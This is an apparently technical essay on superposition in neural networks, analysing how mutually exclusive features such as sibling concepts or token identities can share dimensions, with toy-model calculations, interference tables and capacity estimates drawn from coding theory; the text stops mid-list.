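# Mutually exclusive concepts in superposition: how features that never occur together share dimensions

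## Background: features, superposition and concepts that exclude one another

Superposition occurs when a layer of a neural network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as whether a text mentions a dog. The dimensions are the numbers that the layer computes for each input. A layer with 1,000 dimensions has only 1,000 fully separate directions, so any further features have to share dimensions with others, and features that share can corrupt each other's values.

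Mutually exclusive features are never present together. A purebred dog is not both a poodle and a beagle, and one position in a text does not hold both "cat" and "the". A network should therefore be able to represent such features in shared dimensions with little interference. It is less obvious how much this increases the number of features a network can represent, and the answer depends on definitions that are easy to confuse.

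### Features as directions

A layer's output for one input is a list of numbers, its activations, which we can picture as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) write this arrow as a sum, z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + …, where aᵢ is the direction of feature i and zᵢ is its value on this input. In one of their examples, a headline about Novak Djokovic beating Rafael Nadal at Wimbledon should give positive values to features for tennis, each player, an event in England and a one-sided win, while a feature for algebraic geometry stays at zero. A feature is active when its value is above zero, and features are sparse when each is active on few inputs.

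Arithmetic on word vectors is part of the evidence that models represent features as directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) cites the well-known case in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives "queen". But one direction per feature is a simplification. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, mentions quantities that language models represent along curves and concepts that take up several dimensions.

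At most m directions can be perpendicular to one another in m dimensions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with m. In superposition, a model uses these almost perpendicular directions to represent more features than it has dimensions. Language models seem to do this. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, analysed four families of open models and found strong superposition, in which a model represents all of its features and their directions overlap.

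### The standard toy model

Much of the theory starts from a very small network that Elhage and colleagues trained on artificial data. The experimenters choose the features, so nobody has to guess what the network represents. Each input is a list x of n feature values. Every value is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise falls anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal chance. The network squeezes the n values into m dimensions, with m smaller than n, and then tries to restore them:

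h = Wx

x' = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W is a table of weights with m rows and n columns, and its column Wᵢ is the direction of feature i. The vector h is the compressed representation. Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, and multiplying h by it takes the dot product of h with every feature direction, which gives one reading per feature. The bias b then adds a constant to each reading, and the ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. These three steps make up the readout. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the squared error Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x'ᵢ)², where Iᵢ is the importance the experimenters assign to feature i.

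How the trained network represents features depends on how sparse they are. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

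The equation is easier to read for a single feature:

x'ᵢ = ReLU( ‖Wᵢ‖² xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ) xⱼ + bᵢ )

The first term is the signal. The sum after it is the interference, the false contribution that other active features make to the reading of feature i. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) split the reconstruction this way in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, and point out that interference can also help when features tend to occur together. For each pair of features, the dot product Wᵢ · Wⱼ sets the size of the interference. For directions of length one, it is 0 when they are at right angles, 1 when they coincide and −1 when they are opposite. A positive dot product raises the reading and a negative one lowers it.

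If only one feature is active, negative interference on an absent feature causes no error, because the ReLU turns the negative reading into zero, the correct value. Removing small positive interference also requires a negative bias. If two directions of length one have a dot product of 0.1, and feature j is active at 1 while feature i is absent, then i has a false reading of 0.1. A bias of −0.1 removes it, but also makes a true value of 1 read as 0.9. Lengthening both directions to a squared length of 1.11 and using a bias of −0.11 keeps the false reading at zero and makes a true 1 read as 1, but a true 0.5 then reads as 0.44 and a true 0.1 reads as zero.

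Using a bias and a ReLU to filter out interference therefore works better for on/off features than for graded ones, as *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), a study of individual neurons in language models, also notes. The method works only when the total interference is small. Ten active features that each add 0.1 produce a false reading of 1.0, and no bias can remove that without also deleting the real signal. The method also depends on the ReLU, and a purely linear version of the network never gains by storing more than m features.

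### Fractions of a dimension

The simplest case of sharing is the antipodal pair, two features stored in opposite directions on one dimension. With W = [1, −1], the stored value is h = x₁ − x₂. The readout treats a positive h as feature 1 and a negative h as feature 2, which gives the correct value when only one feature is active. When both are active at 1, h is zero and both read as absent.

Elhage and colleagues measure how much of a dimension a feature has to itself with its dimensionality:

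Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ rescaled to length one, and the sum runs over all features, including i itself. The numerator measures how strongly the network represents the feature, and the denominator roughly counts the features that share its direction. A feature at right angles to all the others has D = 1. In an antipodal pair of unit vectors, the denominator is 1² + (−1)² = 2, so each feature has D = 1/2. Three features spread evenly in a plane have D = 2/3 each, and five arranged in a regular pentagon have D = 2/5 each. The dimensionalities in a layer add up to at most m.

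D describes only the layout of the directions, as Shi and colleagues stress, so it doesn't show which features are active together. An antipodal pair has D = 1/2 whether its two features never occur together or constantly do, although the readout is perfect in the first case and poor in the second.

### Parents, siblings and exclusive groups

Many concepts form hierarchies. For example, "dog" is the parent of "poodle" and "beagle", which are siblings. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generate artificial data with this structure to test methods that search for features. A child can be active only if its parent is, so "dog" is active whenever "poodle" is, which is the opposite of exclusion. A separate setting makes siblings exclusive, so that at most one child of a parent is active in each sample. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso justify this setting on the grounds that a single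 entity cannot be both a dog and a bird.

An exclusive group is a set of features of which at most one is active at a time. A clear example is the identity of a token, the word or word fragment that a language model reads as one unit. Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, observe that if the previous token is "the", it cannot be any other token in the vocabulary. They compare such a group to a variable in a program, which holds one value at a time. They also distinguish exclusivity, which holds within particular sets of features, from sparsity, which applies to all features alike.

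Features can be mutually exclusive without belonging to the same parent category. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* gives the hypothetical example of a neuron that represents one feature of Python code and one of romance novels, two kinds of text that rarely appear together.

Whether two concepts exclude each other depends on the unit of text considered. A token position holds only one token, but a sentence can compare poodles with beagles. So "the current word is *poodle*" excludes "the current word is *beagle*", while "this passage discusses poodles" does not exclude "this passage discusses beagles". A language model may well represent both kinds of feature at the same position. Prieto and colleagues use blocks of 20 lines or paragraphs, in which the names of different months often occur together. Even at a single position, exclusion depends on what exactly each feature describes. At the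 second word of "social security", "the previous token is *social*" and "the current token is *security*" are both active, since they belong to different groups and do not exclude each other.

### Exclusivity and correlation

Searching for strong negative correlations misses rare features that exclude one another, because their correlation is close to zero. Suppose two on/off features are each active with probability p and never together. The average of their product is zero, so their covariance is 0 − p² = −p². Each has variance p(1 − p), so their correlation is −p/(1 − p).

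| Frequency p of each feature | Correlation if exclusive | Expected joint occurrences in a million positions if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 250,000 |
| 0.1 | −0.11 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | −0.01 | 100 |
| 0.001 | −0.001 | 1 |

At p = 0.01, a perfectly exclusive pair has a correlation of about −0.01, which is hard to distinguish from zero. A better test, based on the last column, is to count joint occurrences and compare them with the number expected by chance. This test needs a lot of data. If two features are independent and each is active once in a thousand positions, a million positions should contain about one joint occurrence, so finding none is only weak evidence that the features exclude one another.

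A more negative correlation also doesn't mean that a pair is closer to exclusive. Two features that are each active on 30% of inputs and active together on 5% have a correlation of −0.19, which is much more negative than that of the exclusive pair at p = 0.01. Such features are anticorrelated, meaning that they are active together less often than independent features would be. Exclusive features are the extreme case because they are never active together.

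### The question in measurable form

Shi and colleagues list seven meanings of "capacity" in this literature. The relevant one here is effective feature capacity, the number of features that a readout can recover to a stated accuracy from a given number of dimensions. Their own "packing degree" is the closest measure to this, and counts the recoverable features per dimension for a fixed readout, error tolerance and input distribution. They score accuracy by R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the feature's variance, so a perfect reading scores 1 and always guessing the average scores 0.

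Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, ask how many dimensions a layer needs to store a given number of features if at most k are active at once and no reading may be off by more than ε. They require this accuracy for every combination of up to k active features. Combinations that include mutually exclusive features never occur, so the requirement need not cover them.

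The question is then how many more features fit if siblings exclude one another, with the dimensions, the accuracy and the frequency of each feature held fixed. Frequency must be held fixed because rare features are easy to store whether or not they are exclusive. An experimenter can easily change frequency by accident. When several siblings are active in one sample, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's generator keeps one at random and switches off the others, which makes every sibling rarer. In their standard data set, they adjust the starting probabilities to compensate.

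The comparison also needs a baseline. Two reasonable choices are a set of independent features with the same frequencies and a set of sibling features that do not exclude each other. Such siblings occur together far more often than independent features do. If "dog" is active on 2% of inputs, and each of two children is independently active on half of those, then each child is active on 1% of inputs and the two occur together on 0.5%, which is fifty times the rate for independent features. Exclusivity will therefore look more valuable against the second baseline.

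The antipodal pair shows how the benefit of exclusivity depends on feature frequency. Two on/off features share one dimension, and the readout must reach an R² of at least 0.95. If the features are independent and each is active 10% of the time, both are active on 1% of inputs, and the readout then misses both. This lowers the score to 0.89, so the dimension is better used for only one of them. If the features are exclusive, with the same frequencies, the pair scores 1 and the dimension can hold both. At a frequency of 1%, however, the independent pair already scores 0.99, so exclusivity does not increase the number of features the dimension can hold.

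## Theory: why features that never occur together can share a direction cheaply

Two features that share a direction can interfere in two ways, which *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee et al.) calls alternating and simultaneous interference. Alternating interference is the error that can arise when only one feature is active, because part of its signal leaks into the reading of the other. Simultaneous interference is the error that arises when both are active and their signals mix. Mutually exclusive features cause only alternating interference, which does little harm because a readout can remove leakage much more easily than it can separate mixed signals.

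### What a threshold can fix

Suppose "poodle" and "beagle" are on/off features whose directions have length one and a dot product of 0.5. The readout for "poodle" adds a bias of −0.5, applies a ReLU, and doubles the result so that the output is still 1 when only "poodle" is on.

| Active features | Raw reading of "poodle" | After bias, ReLU and doubling | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
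| Beagle only | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Poodle only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1.5 | 2 | 1 |

The threshold removes alternating interference completely, since it only has to separate a high reading (1) from a low one (0.5). When both features are active, "poodle" reads at twice its true strength. To correct this, the readout would have to give the same output for 1 and 1.5 but a different output for 0.5. A single ReLU can't do this, because its output keeps rising with its input. A network could subtract one ReLU from another to get a response that rises and then levels off, but that takes an extra unit per feature.

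The sign of the overlap also matters. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) treats positive dot products as the harmful kind because they produce false activations. That is right for alternating interference, but a negative dot product does harm when both features are active. If the dot product is −0.5, two features with a true value of 1 would each read as 0.5.

Prieto and colleagues show that mixing can be useful when features usually occur together, because each can supply part of the other's reading, as "December" does for "Christmas" in their word data. In the extreme case, two features always have the same value x and share one direction with a squared length of 0.5. Each feature's reading is then 0.5x from itself plus 0.5x from its partner, which adds up to the correct value. Exclusive features can't help each other in this way, because one is always absent when the other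 is present.

### How often each kind occurs

If two features are independent and each is active with probability p, exactly one is active on a fraction 2p(1 − p) of inputs and both are active on a fraction p². *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* (Nanda, 2023) gives the example of an antipodal pair whose features are each present 1% of the time. The pair is useful about 2% of the time and fails badly 0.01% of the time.

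The benefit of representing a feature is also proportional to p. As features become rarer, the benefit and the alternating interference therefore fall at about the same rate, while simultaneous interference falls much faster. Gurnee and colleagues infer that simultaneous interference largely determines whether a network uses superposition.

The loss of the toy model leads to the same conclusion. Elhage and colleagues split it into separate terms for inputs with zero active features, one, two, and so on. The one-feature term contains only alternating interference, and simultaneous interference appears in the terms for two or more. *Toy Models and Tegum Products* (Jermyn, 2022) examines the case where features are so sparse that the terms for zero and one dominate. The zero term penalises positive biases, so training makes the biases negative, which cancels small interference. Only overlaps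 large enough to overcome the bias still add to the loss. At most one feature in an exclusive group is active at a time, so the group behaves like very sparse features even when its members are common.

### The antipodal pair, step by step

In an antipodal pair, h = x₁ − x₂, and without a bias the readout gives x'₁ = ReLU(h) and x'₂ = ReLU(−h). When one feature is absent, the readout recovers the other exactly, so errors occur only when both are active. Suppose each feature's value, when active, is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

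If feature 1 is active at 0.8 and feature 2 at 0.3, then h = 0.5. Feature 1 reads as 0.5 and feature 2 as zero, so each is off by 0.3, the smaller of the two values. No better readout could repair this, because feature 1 alone at 0.5 produces exactly the same h. In general, the squared errors add up to

2 · min(x₁, x₂)²

The square of the smaller of two such values averages 1/6, so a collision adds 1/3 to the loss on average. Independent features collide on p² of inputs, so their expected loss from collisions is p²/3. For exclusive features this loss is zero because they never collide.

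The alternative is to give the whole dimension to feature 1 and leave feature 2 out. If the model always outputs zero for feature 2, the expected squared error is p/3, because the square of an active value averages 1/3. Always outputting feature 2's average value instead lowers the error to p/3 − p²/4.

| Frequency p of each feature | Cost of leaving one out | Cost of sharing, if independent | Cost of sharing as a share of leaving one out |
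|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.104 | 0.083 | 80% |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.0033 | 11% |
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.000033 | 1% |
| 0.001 | 0.00033 | 0.00000033 | 0.1% |

The last column shows how much exclusivity can help. At a frequency of 0.5, collisions between independent features cancel most of the benefit of storing the second feature, and exclusivity restores it. At 0.001, independent features that share a direction already get 99.9% of the possible benefit.

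This limits Huang and Hahn's claim that mutual exclusivity could be a more fundamental condition for superposition than sparsity. They are right that the harm comes from features being active together, and that exclusivity prevents this however often each feature occurs. But when features are rare and independent, sparsity alone prevents nearly all of it.

Exclusivity is more valuable when features differ in importance. If feature 1 matters far more than feature 2, even rare damage to feature 1 can outweigh the benefit of storing feature 2. For independent features, the formulas above imply that sharing is better than leaving feature 2 out only if feature 1 is less than 2/p − 2.5 times as important as feature 2. This limit is 17.5 times at a frequency of p = 0.1 and about 200 times at p = 0.01. Exclusive features have no such limit, so they can share a dimension however much their importance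 differs.

### Overlap that never takes effect

The angle between two directions is therefore a poor measure of how much their features interfere. In *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, Costa and Tolooshams (2026) define effective interference as the product of three quantities: the dot product of the two directions, how often both features are active, and the average product of their values when both are active. For the antipodal pair above, this is −1 × p² × 1/4 = −p²/4 if the features are independent and zero if they are exclusive.

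The measure leaves out alternating interference, so two mutually exclusive features with a dot product of 0.9 score zero. Each feature still produces a strong false reading of the other, which the readout has to remove.

Costa and Tolooshams also show how training can separate the directions of features that occur together while leaving others alone. They analyse sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The simplest version has no bias and uses the same directions, each of length one, for reading and writing. When only two features are active and their directions overlap, a small training step generally pushes those directions towards a right angle. Two features that are never active together never receive this push. The push is weaker in SAEs with a bias or with separate directions for reading and writing,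 because they can compensate for some overlap in other ways.

Features can also share dimensions because they are related. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes this structural sharing from incidental sharing, which is between features that rarely or never occur together. In its example, "rock", "paper" and "scissors" share one subspace, and "heads" and "tails" share another at right angles to the first. The members of each group are related, but they also exclude one another, since a player picks one shape per round and a coin lands on one side. The layout alone is therefore not enough to tell whether the relationship or the exclusion explains the sharing.

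### A hundred breeds under one parent

The chance that at least two features in a group are active at once grows quickly with the size of the group. *Alternative Models of Superposition* (Roe and Goldstein, 2025) considers five independent features, each active on 5% of inputs. Exactly one is active on about 20% of inputs, and more than one on about 2%.

The risk is greater among siblings, which occur only where their parent does. Imagine 100 dog breeds, each active on 1% of the inputs that involve a dog, and suppose that they are independent of one another given "dog". The number of active breeds then varies as follows:

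- none: 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37% of dog inputs
- exactly one: 100 × 0.01 × 0.99⁹⁹, or about 37%
- two or more: the remaining 26%

Any given pair of breeds is active together on only 0.01% of dog inputs, but 100 breeds form 4,950 pairs. If "dog" is active on 2% of all inputs, two or more breeds are active on about 0.53% of all inputs. For 100 unrelated features that are each active on 0.02% of inputs, the same overall frequency as each breed, this happens on only about 0.02%. Features that are rare across a whole data set can therefore still be active together often if they share a parent.

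Exclusivity removes all of these collisions. With the frequencies held fixed, it also removes the dog inputs with no breed, because 100 exclusive breeds at 1% each cover every dog input. Alternating interference becomes more common, since inputs with exactly one active breed rise from 37% of dog inputs to 100%. The benefit of exclusivity therefore depends on a readout that handles leaks well.

Not every collision causes an error. If the network stores the breeds as 50 antipodal pairs, with the pairs at right angles to one another, a collision causes an error only when it involves two opposite breeds. That happens on about 0.5% of dog inputs, so exclusivity prevents few errors. In a much smaller space, most breeds overlap with many others, and most of the collisions in the 26% cause some error. Exclusivity therefore helps most when a network packs siblings into few dimensions.

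### Graded values are harder than on/off values

Packing more than 2m feature directions into m dimensions forces some pairs to have positive dot products. Removing the resulting interference then requires a threshold, which distorts graded values such as an object's height. Gurnee and colleagues explain that alternating interference makes a small value of the true feature hard to distinguish from a large value of an interfering one. If the "poodle" and "beagle" directions have a dot product of 0.3, a raw reading of 0.3 for "poodle" could mean a weak poodle signal or a beagle signal at full strength.

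The cost is easy to calculate for an exclusive group. Let c be the largest positive dot product between any two members. A bias of −c, followed by division by 1 − c, restores on/off features exactly but lowers graded values between c and 1 and sets smaller ones to zero. If the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the squared error of an active feature averages

c²/3

compared with 1/3 for a feature that always reads as zero. In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions have a dot product of 0.31, so about 10% of the error remains. At a dot product of 0.9, 81% remains and storing the feature achieves little. The number of neighbours makes no difference, because only one of them can leak at a time.

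On/off features can be read out at much larger overlaps if the activations are precise. At c = 0.99, the readout has to multiply the remaining signal by 100, which also turns a disturbance of 0.01 into an error of 1.

Toy models show a similar contrast, but they do not isolate its cause. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained networks with two hidden dimensions on inputs made from 10,000 sparse features. With a large data set, the networks represented five of the features as a pentagon. With a small one, they memorised whole training examples and spaced them evenly around a circle. Henighan and colleagues note that, with unlimited numerical precision, any number of examples could fit in the two dimensions if the inputs are at right angles to one another and of equal length. But a memorised example both resembles an on/off feature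 and excludes every other example, so the experiment can't show which property allows the tighter packing, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge. By the calculation above, a readout with a bias and a ReLU needs both properties for exact recovery. Graded values leave an error of c²/3 even in an exclusive group, and on/off features that occur together still interfere with one another.

Part of the difficulty with graded values comes from reading each feature separately. If "beagle" is active at 1, "beagle" reads as 1 and "poodle" as 0.3. If "poodle" is active at 0.3, "poodle" also reads as 0.3, and "beagle" as 0.09. Choosing the largest reading identifies the right breed in both cases, as long as only one breed is active and the directions have equal length.

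Roe and Goldstein trained a network without a ReLU that could represent more features when they never occurred together. The network had two dimensions for 100 graded features. Training scored only its output for one target feature and ignored false readings for the others. The researchers counted a feature as represented if its own output was the highest when it was active alone. When other features were almost always weakly active during training, 31 of the 100 passed this test. When only one feature was active at a time, it was fairly easy to get more than 50 to pass. One reader objected that ignoring absent features makes the task unrealistically easy, because a network must also read its features with little error. This objection applies to networks that use each reading separately, but a later step that selects the largest reading could still work despite the false readings.

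A category such as colour can be rewritten as a set of on/off features, one for each value, but whether a feature is graded also depends on how the network detects it. Detecting the phrase "social security" takes only two tokens, so the result is close to all or nothing. Whether a text is in French is also a yes-or-no fact, but Gurnee and colleagues point out that a network may have to add up many small pieces of evidence to detect it, which gives a graded value closer to a probability. Mutually exclusive features can then be partly active together. For example, a short passage in one language may contain some evidence for both Spanish and Portuguese, which brings back simultaneous interference.

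## Theory: how much capacity exclusivity and hierarchy can add

### One exclusive group

If only one on/off feature is active at a time, any number of them can fit in two dimensions. Suppose a network spaces n directions of length one evenly around a circle. When one feature is active, its own reading is 1, and the next-highest readings, those of its two neighbours, are cos(2π/n). The gap between the right reading and its nearest rivals is therefore

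1 − cos(2π/n)

A threshold inside this gap correctly identifies the active feature for any n. The pentagon that Elhage and colleagues found in training is the case n = 5. One dimension can hold only two such features, because a single threshold can separate one point on a line from the others only if that point lies at one end.

The gap shrinks roughly as 1/n², so in practice noise and numerical precision limit how many features the circle can hold. The last two columns of the table show, for two kinds of readout, how large a disturbance to the activation vector can be without ever causing a mistake.

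| Features on the circle | Gap | Tolerance of a fixed threshold | Tolerance when choosing the largest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| 12 | 0.13 | 0.067 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.031 |

A threshold in the middle of the gap fails as soon as a disturbance shortens the vector by half the gap. Choosing the largest reading is more robust, because shortening the vector scales all the readings by the same factor and doesn't change which is largest. With 100 features, this method tolerates about 30 times as much disturbance as the threshold. Numerical precision can still be too low to resolve the gap. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in neural networks, neighbouring values just below 1 are about 0.004 apart, twice the gap for 100 features.

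A crowded circle also limits what later neurons can compute in one step. With four features on the circle, no neuron with a single threshold can respond to two opposite ones and ignore the other two. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023), an informal note on how networks combine features, describes the same drawback in very dense codes, where a linear readout can't select most sets of the stored items. A network can get around this by first recovering the features separately and then combining them, but this takes an extra layer.

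### Adding dimensions

More dimensions widen the gap, and the number of features that fit at a given gap grows exponentially. Edmonds (2024), in *Random Superposition*, an informal draft, proves this with random directions. The dot product of two random directions of length one in d dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/√d. The chance that it exceeds ε is at most e^(−ε²d/2). Since n directions form about n²/2 pairs, a random draw has at least an even chance of containing no pair with an overlap above ε, as long as n is at most

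e^(ε²d/4)

Equivalently, 4 ln(n)/ε² dimensions are enough for n directions with overlaps of up to ε. For 100,000 exclusive features, about the size of a language model's vocabulary, this is 57 dimensions if overlaps of up to 0.9 are acceptable, 185 for overlaps of up to 0.5 and 1,152 for overlaps of up to 0.2. A careful arrangement could need fewer dimensions than these, which are enough for a random one. In d dimensions, up to d + 1 features can avoid positive overlaps altogether by pointing to the corners of a simplex, the generalisation of a triangle to more dimensions.

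An exclusive group can use the end of this range that needs the fewest dimensions. Only one member is active at a time, so any overlap below 1 leaves a gap between that member's readout and the others'. Features that are active together need much smaller overlaps, because their interference adds up.

### The baseline: independent features

Language models represent many active features at once, so the more relevant case is a large number of features with k active at a time. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, studied this case for independent features. They trained the standard toy model, mostly with 10,000 equally important features, and varied its width (the number of hidden dimensions). In narrow networks, some features had directions of substantial length and the rest had directions of almost zero length, even though all the features were statistically identical.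 Above a critical width, every feature's direction had substantial length. With 50 features active on average, this happened at widths of 350 and above.

The critical width grows in proportion to

k · log(n/k)

Each additional feature adds interference to all the others, and below the critical width this interference adds more error than representing the feature removes. Even a feature that has a direction can be hard to read. In the theory that Guo and colleagues use to explain their results, the error of the represented features at the critical width is about half what it would be if the network ignored them, giving an R² of about 0.5. The error then falls in inverse proportion to the width, so an R² of 0.95 would take roughly ten times the critical width.

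Guo and colleagues also varied how much the number of active features changes from input to input, while keeping its average fixed. More variation raised the critical width. Exclusivity can remove this variation, because 20 exclusive groups with one active member each always contribute exactly 20 active features, whereas siblings that don't exclude each other tend to occur in bursts. The benefit over independent features should be small, however. For modest variation, the extra loss in their theory scales with the variance of the number of active features divided by the square of its mean, which is only 0.05 when an average of 20 independent features are active. Their simulated features were also interchangeable, so the experiment had no groups whose members a network could have arranged differently.

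*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) provides another baseline by analyzing when the toy model's readout identifies exactly which on/off features are active. If active features occur at random, the readout almost always succeeds with up to about d/log n of them, given suitable directions. The paper's guarantees for every possible combination cover only about √d active features, because in some combinations many features leak into the same reading.

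Their colour example shows why ruling out combinations lets features fit in fewer dimensions. Red, green and blue can share a plane if their directions point to the corners of a triangle, but some colours then coincide. For example, a dark red with one third of full red and no green or blue is at the same point as a salmon with full red and two thirds each of green and blue. If at most two of the three features can be active, salmon is excluded and every remaining colour has its own point.

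### Counting the patterns

Counting the possible patterns of active features gives an estimate of how much capacity exclusivity adds. Suppose a layer's width and noise limit it to a fixed number of distinguishable states. Suppose also that there are 10,000 on/off features, with exactly 20 active at a time. If any 20 can be active, there are about 2²⁰⁵ patterns, so specifying one takes about 205 bits. If the features instead form 20 exclusive groups of 500, with one active member in each, there are 500²⁰ patterns, and specifying one takes about 179 bits.

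The exclusive groups could therefore grow to about 1,200 members each before they used up the 205 bits, for a total of about 24,000 features, or 2.4 times as many. These figures are a direct count for an invented example, not results from a trained network. *Least Squares Superposition Codes of Moderate Dictionary Size* (Barron and Joseph, 2010), a paper on communication codes, had already made the general comparison. A free choice of k features out of n allows about nᵏ/k! patterns, and one choice from each of k groups allows (n/k)ᵏ. For the same number of patterns, the grouped code can therefore have more features by a factor of the k-th root of kᵏ/k!, which is 1.4 for two groups and approaches e, about 2.7, for many.

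Part of this gain comes from making the features rarer. In a group of 500, each feature is active on 0.2% of inputs, but in a group of 1,200 on only 0.08%. To hold the frequency fixed, the number of groups has to grow instead of their size. An independent feature with frequency p then costs

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits on average. In an exclusive group that always has one active member, each feature costs only the first term. The second term is the cost of recording that the feature is absent, which exclusivity saves because the active member already implies that all the others are absent.

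| Frequency of each feature | Size of each exclusive group | Extra features for the same number of bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 41% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 22% |
| 0.002 | 500 | 16% |

Exclusivity doubles the number of features when each is active half the time, as with an antipodal pair, and adds much less when features are rare. It adds even less if groups are often empty. If the 10,000 features form 100 groups of 100 and only 20 groups are active at a time, the patterns take about 202 bits. Enlarging the groups until the patterns take 205 bits would add only 11% more features.

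Counting patterns shows how many states a layer must distinguish, but not whether a dot product, a bias and a ReLU can distinguish them. A readout this simple may use only a small part of the available bits, so exclusivity could help it by more or less than these percentages.

### What a simple readout can use

With random directions and a fixed threshold, exclusivity brings no benefit if the number of active features stays the same. When the same 10,000 features share 1,000 dimensions, each of the 20 active features adds a small random error to every other feature's reading, and together these errors have a standard deviation of about 0.14. The best common threshold is then about 0.63, somewhat above the midpoint because absent features far outnumber active ones, and the readout makes about one error per nine inputs. These figures are the same whether or not the 20 active features come from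 20 different groups, because the interference depends only on how many features are active.

A readout that chooses the largest reading within each group does much better, making a mistake on only about one input in 500. A fixed threshold would need about 1,600 dimensions to match that. Both readouts use the same directions, so the whole benefit comes from comparing siblings.

The network can also give each group its own dimensions, at right angles to those of the other groups, so that features in different groups don't interfere. Because features in the same group are never active together, a bias and a ReLU can then recover every allowed pattern of on/off features exactly, provided the noise is smaller than the gap allows. The following table applies the circle and the random-direction formula to 20 groups of 500 features.

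| Dimensions per group | Total dimensions | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 0.00008 |
| 31 | 620 | 0.1 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 0.5 |

For comparison, suppose that any 20 of the 10,000 features can be active. Ivanitskiy and colleagues analyse an especially favourable layout called an equiangular tight frame, in which all overlaps have the same size μ, some positive and some negative. In the worst case, an absent feature reads 20μ and an active one reads 1 − 19μ, so a threshold can separate them only if μ is below 1/39. But μ can't be smaller than

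√((n − d) / (d(n − 1)))

a limit known as the Welch–Rankin bound. For 10,000 features, this requires more than 1,320 dimensions, even if a frame of the right size exists, and the gap at that width is close to zero. The exclusive groups manage a gap of 0.1 in less than half as many dimensions, using nothing better than random directions within each group.

Exclusivity can reduce the number of dimensions a simple readout needs by more than the pattern count suggests. The count allowed only a 13% reduction in bits, from 205 to 179. The reduction here is larger because a threshold that must work for every combination has to handle worst cases that exclusivity rules out. If occasional errors are acceptable, independent features need fewer dimensions and the advantage shrinks.

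### How close a better readout can get

Barron and Joseph developed codes with almost exactly this structure. A sender has a dictionary of random vectors, divided into sections, and encodes a message by choosing one vector from each section. The sender transmits their sum over a noisy channel, and the receiver has to work out which vectors were chosen. Each section is an exclusive group, and the number of entries in each vector corresponds to the number of dimensions.

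Barron and Joseph prove that such a code can reach the Shannon capacity, the highest rate at which any code can reliably send information over a channel. The capacity per dimension is ½ log₂(1 + s), where s is the ratio of signal power to noise power. At a ratio of 15, this is 2 bits, so the 20 groups of 500 would need about 90 dimensions and a free choice of 20 features about 102. These figures are idealised, because the proof concerns codes with many sections and there are only 20 groups here. They do show that a good enough readout can approach the limit set by the pattern count, with or without exclusivity.

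That readout compares the received vector with every allowed combination and picks the closest, which is far too slow in practice. Barron and Joseph also discuss a faster method, which takes the dot product of the received vector with each candidate vector, accepts the candidates whose dot products exceed a threshold, subtracts them and repeats on what is left. If all the vectors have equal strength, this method is reliable only up to a lower rate. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 15, the limit is about 0.68 bits per dimension instead of 2, so the same groups would need about 265 dimensions. In *Fast Sparse Superposition Codes have Exponentially Small Error Probability* (2012), Joseph and Barron close this gap by giving different groups different strengths.

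A neural network could in principle do something similar over several layers, writing some groups more strongly than others. A single ReLU step can't, because subtracting the features already identified takes a further step.

Barron and Joseph treat the restriction to one vector per section mainly as a convenience that simplifies encoding and analysis. Without it, a dictionary smaller by a factor of e could send the same number of messages. This factor is a disadvantage of exclusivity when the goal is to send many messages with a small dictionary, but an advantage when the goal is to fit many features into a small space.

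### What hierarchy adds

Hierarchy rules out far more patterns than exclusivity does. In *Model-Based Compressive Sensing*, Baraniuk, Cevher and colleagues (2008) studied how restricting the allowed patterns helps to recover a long list of mostly zero values from a few weighted sums. Each weighted sum, or measurement, corresponds to one dimension. A sufficient number of random measurements is the sum of two terms, one proportional to the logarithm of the number of allowed patterns and the other proportional to k, the number of nonzero values.

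For a free choice of k values out of n, this gives a requirement on the order of k·log(n/k), and exclusive groups don't change that order. If the measurements may distort squared lengths by up to 10%, the requirement from the formula is only about 7% lower for the 20 groups of 500 than for a free choice of 20 features. In a tree where a child can be active only if its parent is, the requirement drops to the order of k and no longer depends on n.

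A binary tree with 1,024 leaves has 2,047 features, counting the parents at every level. Suppose 11 of them are active.

- If any 11 may be active, specifying the pattern takes about 96 bits.
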